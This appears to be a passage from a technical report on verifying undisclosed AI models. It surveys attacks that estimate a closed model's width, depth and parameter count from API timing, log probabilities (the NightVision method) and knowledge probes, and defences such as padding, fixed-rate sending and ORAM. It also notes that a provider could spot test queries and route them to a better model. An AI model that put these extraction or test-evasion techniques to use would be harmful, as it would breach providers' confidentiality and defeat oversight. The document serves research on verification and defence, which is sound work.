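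Response delays are measured in seconds, so a large model on fast hardware can look like a small one on slow hardware. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines these delays with other measurements to estimate a model's depth and parameter count.

### What the prover learns from the verifier's queries

The verifier's queries also give the prover information. With an ordinary API or a zero-knowledge proof, the prover has to run the model on the test questions, so it receives all of them in readable form. After one round of testing, it can train its next model to answer those questions, so the verifier needs new ones.

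An enclave can hide the text of the questions, but an operator who sees the traffic may still recognise them. The operator is better placed than the eavesdroppers in these studies because it has the model and can record as many sample replies as it likes. If it suspects that the verifier is using a public benchmark, it could run those questions on its own model and compare the traffic. Wei and colleagues' eavesdropper worked this way with 50 known questions. Its accuracy fell to between 20 and 40% when it had only similar questions to train on, so unpublished questions offer some protection. If the enclave releases only a final score, the operator has no stream of replies to compare.

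A test can also leave traces on the server. Gu, Li and colleagues point out that checking whether a prompt is cached requires sending it, which adds it to the cache. If customers share the cache, another customer who guesses a test question could confirm that someone has recently asked it. Recovering an unknown question this way is much harder, and Gu, Li and colleagues could not reconstruct prompts token by token.

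Queries designed for precise timing are especially easy to recognise because few customers send thousands of random letters and ask for a single token. The volume can also stand out, since the most thorough version of the caching test uses about 34 million prompt tokens. A prover that noticed such queries could delay only those replies, or send the tests to its best model and ordinary customers to a cheaper one. The verifier can disguise its tests as normal use by varying ordinary prompts, but it then has less control over caching and reply length and needs more queries to reach the same precision.

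## Estimating the size and architecture of a hidden model

If a verifier knows the hardware, it can measure how long a server takes for each extra prompt token and each extra reply token, and convert those times into parameter counts. An attestation lists the GPUs it covers, so the verifier doesn't have to guess the hardware as an ordinary customer would.

### From seconds to parameters

During decoding, the server fetches every active weight from memory for each token. If these weights take up $W$ bytes and the memory delivers $B$ bytes per second, the time per token $t$ satisfies

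$$t \ge \frac{W}{B}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W \le t \cdot B.$$

Eight H200s together read 38.4 terabytes per second from memory and perform up to $7.9 \times 10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The introduction's example model has 64 billion parameters of two bytes each. The server needs about 3.4 milliseconds to read them but only 16 microseconds to do the arithmetic for one token.

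During prefill, the server fetches the weights once for thousands of tokens, so the two operations per token for each active parameter take most of the time. If the verifier makes the prompt longer by $\Delta n$ tokens, the delay grows by about

$$\Delta t \approx \frac{2 \, N_a \, \Delta n}{u \cdot C},$$

where $N_a$ is the number of active parameters, $C$ is the hardware's peak speed, and $u$ is the utilisation, the share of that peak the server achieves.

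A server can always decode more slowly than its memory allows, so decoding speed gives only an upper limit on the bytes read per token. Prefill time gives an estimate of the number of active parameters, but the estimate is only as accurate as the verifier's value for $u$. Both relations apply to the time spent running the model, not the time spent proving, so a verifier who waits for a zero-knowledge proof can use them only if the prover sends the answer before it starts proving.

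### A joint estimate on eight H200s

Suppose an attestation shows eight H200s, and 10,000 extra prompt tokens add 0.4 seconds to the delay. At a utilisation of 40%,

$$N_a \approx \frac{0.4 \times 7.9 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4}{2 \times 10{,}000} \approx 63 \text{ billion}.$$

At 20% utilisation the result is 32 billion, and at 60% it is 95 billion.

The verifier also sees the reply arrive at 50 tokens per second. Each token takes 20 milliseconds, in which the memory can deliver at most 768 gigabytes. That allows up to 384 billion active parameters at 16 bits, or 768 billion at 8 bits. The limit from decoding is compatible with the estimate from prefill, but six times as high. A server that only had to read 63 billion 16-bit weights per token could produce about 300 tokens per second. Real servers are slower because GPUs must exchange results and providers handle many requests together, which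 slows down each one.

Both figures depend on assumptions about how the server works. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Active parameters (from prefill) | Bytes read per decoding step |
|---|---|---|
| All eight GPUs work on this request, with 16-bit arithmetic | 63 billion | At most 768 GB |
| The GPUs use 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast | 126 billion | No change, but each parameter takes up fewer bytes |
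| Other customers' prompts take up half of the 0.4 seconds | 32 billion | No change |
| The server runs two copies of the model on four GPUs each | 32 billion | At most 384 GB |
| Attention adds a tenth to the time for the weights | 57 billion | Includes the stored context as well as the weights |
| Speculative decoding produces three tokens per step | Little change | At most 2,304 GB |

With speculative decoding, the limit of 2,304 gigabytes is useless because it is more than the eight GPUs can hold. The number format affects both the speed of the arithmetic and the size of each weight, but weights can be stored in one format and multiplied in another. For example, an H200 can store weights at 4 bits but has to convert them to a larger format before multiplying.

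### Why total size is harder to obtain

In a mixture-of-experts model, prefill time reflects only the active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 30.5 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion of them per token. A perfect estimate from prefill time would therefore give 3.4 billion, a ninth of the total.

Batching can make some of the other experts visible during decoding. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts in each layer for each token, a server with a single request reads about 3% of the experts in each layer per step. With 128 simultaneous requests that choose experts independently and evenly, it reads about 98%. A dense model reads the same weights however many requests it serves.

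A verifier that can fill the server with its own requests might detect a mixture-of-experts model by how much each step slows down. This attack is inferred from how such models run and has not been tested. The stored contexts of 128 simultaneous conversations would also slow each step, and a provider that spreads the experts over many servers would change the pattern of slowdowns.

### How NightVision recovers the width

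NightVision, the attack that Ellis and colleagues published in July 2026, calibrates on models of known size instead of assuming a utilisation. It first estimates the model's width, then uses response times to estimate its depth and parameter count.

The first phase needs an API that returns the log probability of each generated token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A transformer's last step turns a list of $d$ numbers, $h$, into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

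$$z = W h,$$

where $W$ is a fixed matrix. Suppose an attacker collects these scores in a table with one row per prompt. Every row is a combination of the same $d$ basic rows, however many prompts the table contains. If the width were 2, two different rows would usually be enough to reconstruct all the others. The number of independent rows, called the rank, therefore reveals the width. Log probabilities differ from scores only by one constant per row, which hardly changes the rank.

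In 2024, two research groups, led by Nicholas Carlini and Matthew Finlayson, used this fact to recover the widths of models behind production APIs. They used logit bias, a feature that lets a user make a chosen token less likely. Lowering one token's score makes the top token slightly more probable, and the size of that change reveals the lowered token's original probability. An attacker who repeats this for every token can fill in a whole row of the table. Providers then removed or restricted the feature.

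Without logit bias, an attacker sees a token's log probability only when the model happens to generate that token. NightVision works around this in four steps:

1. It searches for 20,000 prompts that leave the model unsure what comes next. Each is a string of five characters from groups such as emoji, Arabic, Braille and mathematical symbols.
2. It sends each prompt up to a million times at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, and records every token with its log probability.
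3. It builds a table of prompts and tokens, then removes the rows and columns with the most gaps until the table is complete. The remaining tokens are the "common set".
4. It estimates the table's rank and rounds up to a multiple of 128, because most developers choose such widths.

The choice of prompts matters more than the temperature. In one example, the 100 most likely tokens held 68% of the probability after an unfamiliar prompt and 95% after a more predictable one. Raising the temperature reduced these shares to 14% and 34%. Wider models need more samples because the number of tokens in the common set must at least equal the model's width.

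Rounding in the server's arithmetic complicates the last step by adding a little noise to every entry, so the table never has an exact rank of $d$. The attacker therefore looks for the point where the table's patterns become as weak as the noise. The patterns' strength drops sharply at that point with logit bias, but declines gradually with NightVision's data.

At the largest budget, the first phase uses 20 billion requests and about 800 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, these tokens would cost $800,000. To get within 30% of the true width, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the logit-bias attack. A provider would probably notice billions of five-character prompts from one customer.

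### Depth and parameter count from the delay

The second phase needs only about 10 million tokens. It sends very long prompts and asks for a single token in reply, so that the server spends most of its time on attention. For a model with $L$ layers and a prompt of $\ell$ tokens, Ellis and colleagues approximate the delay as

$$T \approx \beta \, L \, \ell^2 d + \alpha.$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from timing open models of known depth and width. The hidden model's delays at different prompt lengths then give the product $L \cdot d$, and dividing by the estimated width $d$ gives the depth $L$.

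The parameter count follows from a formula for the design that Meta's Llama models use:

$$P \approx 2 V d + L \left(2 + 2k + 3f\right) d^2.$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, $k$ is the number of key-value heads divided by the number of attention heads, and $f$ is the feed-forward width divided by $d$. With the default values $k = 1/4$ and $f = 3.5$, the bracketed term equals 13, close to the 12 in the textbook design. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and 128,256 vocabulary entries, the formula gives the correct total of 8.03 billion parameters.

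An error in the estimated width also causes errors in the estimated depth and parameter count. If the estimated width is 25% too low and the timing is perfect, the estimated depth is 33% too high. The parameter count depends on $L \cdot d^2$, so its estimate is about 25% too low.

The formula assumes a dense model. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 48 layers and a width of 2,048. With these dimensions and the default ratios, the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters instead of 30.5 billion. To estimate the model's size correctly, the attacker would also have to know the number and size of its experts.

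### How accurate NightVision is

Ellis and colleagues tested the attack on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters from the Qwen, Granite, Llama, OLMo and SmolLM families. They had developed it on seven others. Each model ran on a single GPU and handled one request at a time.

| Estimate | Models | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Width | All 32 | 23% |
| Width | Mixture-of-experts models only | 9% |
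| Depth and parameter count, given an accurate width | 3 billion parameters or more | About 53% |
| Width, depth and parameter count, using the estimated width throughout | Dense models from 4 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models up to 30 billion | About 40%, 25% and 65% |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because a less accurate width should not make depth easier to estimate. The rows cover different sets of models, which may explain the difference. A cautious reading is that, for models of this size, NightVision estimates depth to within 25–50% and parameter count to within roughly a factor of two.

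The attack estimated the width exactly for 4 of the 32 models and within 10% for 12. The largest errors, 49 to 64%, were for dense models. For Llama 3.1 8B, even the maximum budget was too small, and the attack searched for a width between 1,655 and 3,077 when the true width was 4,096.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models do better because each token passes through only a few experts, but a simpler possible explanation is that the ones they tested are narrow. All of them have a width of 2,048 or less, and narrow models need a smaller common set. The low average error therefore may not carry over to a large model such as DeepSeek-V3, which has a width of 7,168.

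The timing phase fails in several known cases:

- For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, errors in depth and parameter count often exceed 100%, because attention doesn't yet dominate the delay.
- Two Granite models accept only 4,096 tokens, too few for attention to dominate.
- Qwen3.5 models replace some attention layers with a type whose cost grows in proportion to the prompt's length instead of its square, so they need their own value of $\beta$.
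- Older designs with two feed-forward matrices per layer instead of three fit the timing formula less well.

The tests also used information that an attacker may not have. Ellis and colleagues looked up $k$ and $f$ for known models where they could and chose prompt lengths using each model's true dimensions. They also assumed the exact vocabulary size, but this assumption typically changes the parameter count by less than 2%.

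The target's hardware doesn't have to match the attacker's. Transferring the calibration between H200 and A100 GPUs gave errors of around 50%, about the same as on a single type. However, the transfer requires timing other models on the target's hardware. A verifier who learns the GPU type from an attestation can rent the same type and run open models on it, while an ordinary customer could only time other models that the provider happens to serve on the same kind of machine.

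It is unclear how well these methods work on a commercial service, where a frontier model runs on many GPUs for many customers at once. Ellis and colleagues did not test the timing phase on mixture-of-experts deployments or in varied serving conditions.

### Width from timing alone

A provider can block the first phase by not returning log probabilities, but timing may still reveal the width. In the previous section's delay formula, $T(n) = a + bn + cn^2$, the weights coefficient $b$ grows with $L \cdot d^2$ and the attention coefficient $c$ grows with $L \cdot d$, so $b/c$ is proportional to the width $d$. If the GPUs handled both kinds of work equally efficiently, their speed would cancel out of this ratio, and the verifier wouldn't need to know it.

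In practice, Ellis and colleagues found that attention ran at about 0.6 times the speed of the weight multiplications. A verifier that ignored this difference would underestimate the width by 40%, but calibrating on an open model could correct for it. The method also assumes a dense model with a known feed-forward ratio and full attention in every layer. It is derived from the operation counts, and NightVision uses a different method.

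### Price and serving speed

Outsiders were estimating model sizes before any of these methods existed. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used price and serving speed to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had around 400 billion parameters, though it called its estimates for closed models rather uncertain. It put GPT-4o at about 200 billion, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*. The reasoning is that larger models cost more to run, so a low price and a fast reply suggest a small model.

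Open models can be used to check whether price reveals size, because their sizes are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the last quarter of 2025 from AI Ping, a service that routes requests to many providers. Prices did not rise consistently with total parameters, and models with similar numbers of active parameters had different prices. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a price reflects operating costs, capacity, market position and the developer's official price as well as the architecture.

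For most popular models, other providers charged within 5% of the official price, even though their speeds varied widely. A provider's price therefore reveals little about its costs. Its speed may reveal more about its servers than about the model. When AI Ping chose a provider for each request to DeepSeek-V3.2, average throughput was about 90% higher than through the official service. An observer who assumed that both services used the same hardware could have wrongly concluded that the faster one used a model about half the size.

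Several authors work for AI Ping's team and have an interest in showing that the choice of provider matters. They disclose this. The weak relationship between price and size doesn't depend on the routing results.

### Estimating size from what a model remembers

A model's replies contain evidence of its size that doesn't depend on hardware. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses the number of obscure facts the model knows. A better design can help a small model reason, but no model can work out the founding year of a little-known museum by reasoning, so it has to store such facts. Earlier research suggests that models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

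The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, of which 1,311 remained after the removal of ambiguous ones. Some ask when an institution was founded. Others ask for a computer scientist's field and one real paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. The size estimate comes from the relation

$$A = 0.159 \, \log_{10} N + \text{constant},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven levels, and $N$ is the total number of parameters. Every tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points.

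Li fitted this line to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. It explains 91% of the variation in scores ($R^2 = 0.910$). When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median fold error was 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

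A drop of five percentage points in the score halves the estimated size, and a model can lose that much by declining to answer. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is 236 billion parameters, compared with 1.6 trillion for the earlier Opus 4.6. Li attributes the difference to more frequent refusals by Opus 4.8, and he treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. Estimates above a trillion parameters are also less certain, because they are based on very few open models of that size.

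The estimates also depend on the scoring rules. Two outside readers, writing as Sturb and LawrenceC, found that an earlier version did not score answers as described, and that the results for frontier models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li then dropped the penalty. In his own comparison, other penalties would change the estimates by a factor of two to three, depending on the developer.

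Unlike timing, a knowledge test can help estimate the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model. Among such models, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores, while active parameters explain 41%. Facts seem to be spread across all the experts, so the scores reflect even experts that are idle for most tokens.

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates a model's size from its recall of famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić gives the model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 works, such as *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, and asks for the next word. Practically every developer trains on these texts, so differences in recall should mostly reflect size. The method combines the accuracy figures into one score and converts it into a parameter count.

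On 19 dense open models with 8 to 405 billion parameters, the fit was slightly better than Li's ($R^2 = 0.95$), and every prediction for a left-out model was within a factor of two. For mixture-of-experts models, Nikolić claims only a lower bound on size. His bounds held for all 16 he tested but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size, so an observer can't multiply the bound by a fixed number to get the total.

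The two methods can disagree widely about closed models. Nikolić notes that his lower bound for one of OpenAI's Mini models is 12 billion parameters, while an earlier version of Li's probes gave 137 billion. Those figures are compatible because the first is only a lower bound, but the methods' central estimates can also be far apart. For GPT-4.1, Li's current estimate is 2.2 trillion parameters, about 18 times the 122 billion that Nikolić's curve gives.

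Both estimates could be roughly consistent with a mixture-of-experts model of 600 to 700 billion parameters. Li's interval starts at 677 billion, and Nikolić's curve underestimated the size of one open mixture-of-experts model fivefold. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so there is no way to check.

### What verification metadata adds

Metadata mostly narrows the range that outsiders can already estimate for the total parameter count. Suppose the knowledge probes give an estimate of one trillion parameters, with an interval from about 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. If the verifier knows that the model uses 8-bit weights and fits on eight attested H200s, the GPU memory bound lowers the top of the range to 1.13 trillion, which shrinks the range from tenfold to less than fourfold. If the weights might be 4-bit, the range shrinks only to about sevenfold.

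Metadata is more useful for estimating the number of active parameters. If a customer doesn't know whether a service uses 8 or 64 GPUs, their estimate of its computing speed has an eightfold range, even before considering utilisation. An attestation that covers every GPU removes this uncertainty, and calibration on open models can reduce what remains.

Outsiders can only roughly estimate a model's depth, and published tests of NightVision stop at 30 billion parameters. An attestation improves the calibration of the estimate but doesn't include the number of layers. A public circuit or a layer-by-layer proof can reveal the exact number.

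An outsider may need access to log probabilities and hundreds of billions of tokens to estimate a model's width, and the estimate would still be uncertain. Anyone can get the exact width from a public circuit, and an auditor can get it from raw activations.

An outsider learns least about the model's expert structure. Estimates of one trillion total parameters from the knowledge probes and 63 billion active parameters from prefill suggest that the model uses about a sixteenth of its weights per token. But given the ranges above for both estimates, the share could be anywhere from a third to a hundredth. An outsider can therefore conclude that the model probably has experts, but not how many there are or how many handle each token. A public circuit reveals both numbers, while an attestation reveals them only if the measured code is public and has them written into it.

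## Limiting leakage with padding, fixed timing and release rules

A developer who wants to keep such estimates rough has to change what the verifier observes. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes how a defender can make several secrets produce the same observation, as padding does, or add random noise. Comparing these defences requires a measure of how much an observation reveals.

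### Measuring leakage in bits

Let $X$ be the secret, such as a model's size, and $Y$ the observation, such as the length of a proof. $P(y|x)$ is the probability that the secret $x$ leads to the observation $y$. There are three common measures:

- Mutual information is the average drop in the observer's uncertainty, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y)$, where $H$ is the entropy in bits.
- The gain in the best guess compares the chance of guessing $X$ correctly with and without the observation. A doubled chance counts as one bit.
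- Maximal leakage is the largest such gain for any starting beliefs and for anything about $X$ that the observer might want to guess.

Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, prove that maximal leakage has a simple formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(X \to Y) = \log_2 \sum_y \max_x P(y|x).$$

If the secret fully determines the observation, every possible $y$ has some $x$ that produces it with certainty. Each term in the sum is then 1, so the leakage is $\log_2 k$, where $k$ is the number of possible observations.

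Suppose a rival believes that a model has one of four sizes, with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Padding gives proofs one length for the first two sizes and a different length for the other two. Seeing the length raises the rival's chance of guessing the size correctly from 70% to 80%, a gain of 0.19 bits. Mutual information is 0.72 bits, and maximal leakage is one bit. If the rival had thought all four sizes equally likely, its chance would have risen from 25% to 50%, and all three measures would equal one bit.

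Mutual information can badly understate a leak. Issa and colleagues cite an example that compares two leaks of a long random number. With a 64-bit number, the first leak reveals the whole number if it is divisible by eight and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the first nine bits. Mutual information is 8.2 bits for the first leak and 9 bits for the second, so they look about equally serious. But the first reveals the whole number one time in eight, while the second always leaves 55 bits to guess. Maximal leakage is 61 bits for the first leak and 9 bits for the second.

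Averages make more sense for secrets that change often, such as a new encryption key for every session, because one lost key exposes only one session. A developer has one flagship model for months and can't replace its architecture after a leak. The developer also doesn't know what its rivals already believe, but maximal leakage doesn't require this knowledge because it depends only on which values of the secret are possible, not on how likely each one is. The limit also holds for an observer who only wants an approximate answer or can make several guesses.

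Maximal leakage still averages over observations, so a rare but serious disclosure adds little to it. If one reply in 10,000 accidentally included the exact size, and 24 sizes were possible, the leakage per reply would be only 0.003 bits. But an observer who collected 10,000 replies would have a 63% chance of seeing the size. The developer therefore has to calculate the leakage for everything an observer can collect, not just for a single reply.

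### Padding to powers of two

Suppose a computation takes between $2^{30}$ and $2^{40}$ steps, depending on the model, and the prover adds dummy steps up to the next power of two. An observer then sees one of about ten sizes, which leaks 3.3 bits. The padding at most doubles the work. If the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the average factor is

$$\int_0^1 2^u \, du = \frac{1}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44.$$

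The prover can also choose narrower or wider classes. If each class spans a factor of $r$, the padded size averages $(r-1)/\ln r$ times the original.

| Span of each class | Number of classes | Leakage | Highest cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.19 | 40 | 5.3 bits | 1.19 times | 1.09 times |
| 2 | 10 | 3.3 bits | 2 times | 1.44 times |
| 4 | 5 | 2.3 bits | 4 times | 2.16 times |
| 32 | 2 | 1 bit | 32 times | 8.9 times |
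| 1,024 | 1 | 0 bits | 1,024 times | 148 times |

Hiding the last bit takes by far the most resources. Merging ten classes into five removes one bit of leakage and raises average resource use by half. Merging the last two classes into one also removes one bit, but makes average resource use almost 17 times as high.

Padding can also influence which models developers build. A model just above a class boundary costs almost twice as much to run as one just below it, so a developer would rather stay below. A rival who sees the class could reasonably guess that the model's size is near the upper end. The leakage is still at most 3.3 bits, but the rival learns more about the model's size than it would if sizes were spread out within each class.

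### Noise, buckets and repeated queries

Random noise gives less protection as the observer repeats a query. Suppose a model belongs to one of two size classes, and noise makes the observer see the wrong class 40% of the time. A single observation leaks $\log_2(2 \times 0.6) = 0.26$ bits. If the observer repeats the query 101 times and picks the class seen most often, it is right about 98% of the time, which raises the leakage to 0.97 bits out of a possible one.

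Even tiny timing differences can reveal a secret key. In *Øzone*, Aweke and Austin (2017) attacked a program for AES, a standard encryption method, on a simulated processor. The program was already strongly protected. It had no branches that depended on its input, and the cache was emptied at the start of each run, but its running time still varied slightly with the input. Averaging over about a thousand runs for each input value exposed this variation, which let them recover the whole key.

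Their remedy is to make the program take exactly the same number of processor cycles every time. The program runs alone on a processor core, follows one fixed path and uses a small memory without a cache. These restrictions suit short pieces of code such as an encryption routine. A dense transformer's calculations also follow a nearly fixed path, but a large model couldn't fit in that memory.

Adding noise can limit leakage with little extra computation. Alvim and colleagues study a program that checks a password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch, which reveals how much of the attempt was correct. Checking every bit each time would hide this but waste work, and they show that random choices can give a good compromise between the two. This compromise is less attractive for a hidden model, because a verifier may be able to repeat the same query thousands of times. Issa and colleagues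 find that independent noise does worse than rounding observations to a few fixed values, as measured by maximal leakage.

With fixed classes, repeating a query reveals nothing new, because the observer sees the same padded size or duration each time. This holds only if the true values stay some distance from the class boundaries. If a proof's run time varies from 298 to 302 seconds and the boundary is at 300, the share of proofs in each class reveals that the true time is close to 300 seconds.

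A verifier can still learn more by combining results from different queries. If a model performs 128 billion operations per token and the prover pads the total for each prompt to a power of two, the padded total doubles from $2^{47}$ to $2^{48}$ operations when the prompt grows from 1,099 to 1,100 tokens. A verifier can find this jump with about ten queries by repeatedly halving the range between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and can then calculate the number of operations per token to within 0.1%.

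The prover can prevent this by padding the model's operation count per token before multiplying it by the prompt length. If every model in the class performs $2^{37}$ operations per token, the jumps occur at the same prompt lengths for all of them. Without this padding, each new query can leak up to $\log_2 k$ more bits, until the observer knows the whole secret. The total can't exceed the secret's entropy, or the logarithm of the number of possible secrets if the measure is maximal leakage. For the 24 size steps in the introduction's example, that limit is 4.6 bits, which a few queries could reach without the padding.

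### Padding packets and grouping tokens

McDonald and Bar Or measured how well three network traffic defences hide the topic of a conversation. The table uses the same score as their attack results, so a lower score means better protection.

| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each token | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes |
| Groups of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in jumps |
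| Dummy packets at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

All three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which McDonald and Bar Or selected because it was vulnerable and resisted the defences. They tested random padding on live traffic and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the other models. Against an attacker who used only packet sizes, dummy packets lowered the score for Grok 3 mini from 90.0% to 72.1% but had no effect for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

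McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably reduces the risk below a practical level for current attacks. They also show that the attack improves as the eavesdropper collects more data, so this protection may not last. Better attacks can also overcome deployed defences. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation on average by combining several kinds of traffic data with language models that reason about likely text. They examined seven common ways of deploying a language model and found full defences in only one. Most application developers can't add padding because they don't control the streaming format, and sending tokens in large groups makes a service less pleasant to use.

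These figures are about leakage of topics and text, and there seems to be no comparable test of how well the three defences prevent someone from recognising the model. Pouryousef and colleagues conclude that a defence must reshape the whole traffic profile.

Random padding is a particularly poor way to hide the size of the smallest burst, which was one of the clearest clues to the model. If a server pads each burst with a random number of bytes from 0 to 100, about one burst in a hundred gets no padding, so the smallest of 1,000 bursts of the same kind will almost certainly show the true size. Padding every burst to a fixed size would hide it.

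### Sending at a fixed rate

A server can go further and send packets of equal size at equal intervals, filling empty ones with dummy data. McDonald and Bar Or describe this as strong protection that greatly increases bandwidth and delay. For text, the bandwidth may be tolerable, since a 200-byte packet every 20 milliseconds adds up to 10 kilobytes per second, far less than a video call uses. The delay is harder to accept, because a model that could produce 80 tokens per second must slow down to 50, one per packet, or put several tokens in each packet.

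An eavesdropper then sees only how long the reply lasts, which the server can also round up. A verifier, unlike the eavesdropper, can tell the dummies from the real tokens. If the model produces only 30 tokens per second, the verifier will see that two packets in five are dummies. To hide the model's speed from the verifier, the server must also hold back real tokens and release them at a rate that every model in the size class can sustain.

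Delaying tokens makes the user wait longer but needn't use more of the provider's computing power. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) uses such a delay to hide whether a prompt was in the cache. The GPU reuses the cached text and finishes quickly, and a separate gateway delays the reply so that it looks as if the GPU had started from scratch. The gateway delays every token by the same amount, because if it delayed only the first, the following tokens would pile up and arrive in a burst.

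The usual alternative is to stop customers from sharing cached text, which makes the GPU repeat work. Yan and Zhang report that Mirage handles up to 1.6 times as many requests as this approach. The cache can cut waiting times by up to 73%, but Mirage's delays remove that advantage, so it applies them only to sensitive text that someone appears to be probing. A prover hiding its model's size can't be so selective, since any query might be part of a measurement.

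### Predictive mitigation

A fixed delay has to be long enough for the slowest computation, which the prover may not know in advance. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, propose a mitigator, a component that delays a system's outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information. In a simple version, the mitigator adjusts its schedule as follows:

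1. It predicts that results will be ready at regular intervals, for example every second.
2. If a result is ready early, it holds the result until the predicted time.
3. If a result is late, it doubles the interval and starts a new period, called an epoch.

Within an epoch, results appear exactly when predicted, so the observer learns only when each epoch ends. Over a running time of $T$ intervals there can be at most about $\log_2 T$ doublings, and each can happen at one of at most $T$ moments. That allows about $T^{\log_2 T}$ different timing patterns, so the leakage is at most roughly

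$$(\log_2 T)^2 \text{ bits}.$$

For a service that runs for a year with one-second intervals, this is about 620 bits. Without the mitigator, the presence or absence of a result could leak one bit each second, or more than 31 million bits over the year. Askarov and colleagues show that mitigators of this general kind can meet any chosen limit on leakage, but a stricter limit makes the system slower.

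A limit of 620 bits does little to protect a secret as small as a model's size. A verifier could send longer and longer prompts until a result is late. If each prompt is 1% longer than the last, the length of the first late prompt reveals the model's speed to within about 1%. The verifier can repeat this only once per doubling, but it may need only one measurement. A prover can avoid the problem by starting with an interval long enough for the largest model in its class, which makes the mitigator equivalent to a fixed delay. The doubling rule then applies only to unexpectedly slow computations.

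### Hiding memory accesses

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) helps against an operator who can see which parts of memory an enclave uses, where delays don't. It makes any two sequences of memory accesses of the same length look alike. *OTRO* describes a classic design for a table of $N$ entries. The program shuffles the encrypted entries together with $\sqrt{N}$ dummies and keeps a small private store of entries it has already fetched. For each lookup, it searches the private store first, then fetches the entry from the table if it wasn't in the store, or an unused dummy if it was. The operator therefore sees one access to a new, random-looking place each time. After $\sqrt{N}$ lookups the dummies could run out, so the program reshuffles everything.

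With the older design, a table of 128,256 entries, the size of Llama 3.1's vocabulary, has to be reshuffled after every 358 lookups, so one long prompt could trigger many reshuffles. More recent designs arrange the data in a tree and read a whole branch for every lookup. With such a design, splitting text into tokens took about 19 times as long, and users waited 3.1 times as long on average for the first token.

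*OTRO* avoids most of this overhead because a tokenizer's tables never change, so the program can keep several shuffled copies and use some while it reshuffles others. It also starts processing the beginning of a prompt on the GPU while it is still splitting the rest into tokens. For prompts of typical length, users of a confidential server with an H100 waited no longer for the first token than users of an unprotected server. The operator can still see the prompt's length, though rounding it up to one of a few standard sizes makes this less precise.

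Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which memory locations a program reads but doesn't hide how much it reads, so it doesn't conceal a model's size. It adds little protection for a dense model, which reads all its weights in the same order for every token. For a mixture-of-experts model, a server can hide which experts are chosen by reading all of them. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, that means reading nine times as many weights per token when serving a single user. The increase would be much smaller for a server with a large batch of requests, which already reads most of the experts at every step.

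### Decoys, query limits and scheduled batches

Decoy queries mostly protect the verifier. If it hides 100 test questions among 9,900 ordinary ones, and the prover can't tell them apart, a question the prover picks at random has a 1% chance of being a test question. The verifier then needs 100 times as many answers, which may be practical with an enclave but not with zero-knowledge proofs. At 35 minutes per proof, the time Evalyn took in its billion-parameter test, 10,000 proofs would occupy one server for eight months. A prover can also run dummy work so that its power use doesn't reveal when real queries arrive. If its machines are normally busy half the time, this doubles the computation.

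Query limits work best when the secret is large and each query reveals little. Mirage includes such a limit. To recover someone's text from the cache, an attacker has to try many continuations of the same beginning, so Mirage counts these attempts and delays replies once there are too many. It keeps the count separately from the cache, so an attacker can't reset it by filling the cache with other text.

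A query limit would protect hidden models from some methods but not others. Any reasonable limit would stop NightVision's first phase, which can take billions of requests. It might not stop the timing phase, for which 500 prompts of 20,000 tokens each would be enough. If one noisy observation leaks 0.26 bits, as in the two-class example, a limit that guarantees less than one bit of leakage allows only three queries. Rivals could get around a commercial service's limit by opening several accounts, but a prover can count a regulator's queries because the regulator is a single known party.

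Scheduled batches suit verifiers who can wait. Suppose a bank's regulator submits up to 1,000 queries a month and receives all the proofs on the first day of the next month. If the bank always sends a file of the same size, padded with dummy proofs if necessary, the regulator can observe only whether the file was late. This reveals at most one bit per month, or none if the bank allows enough time to always send the file on schedule.

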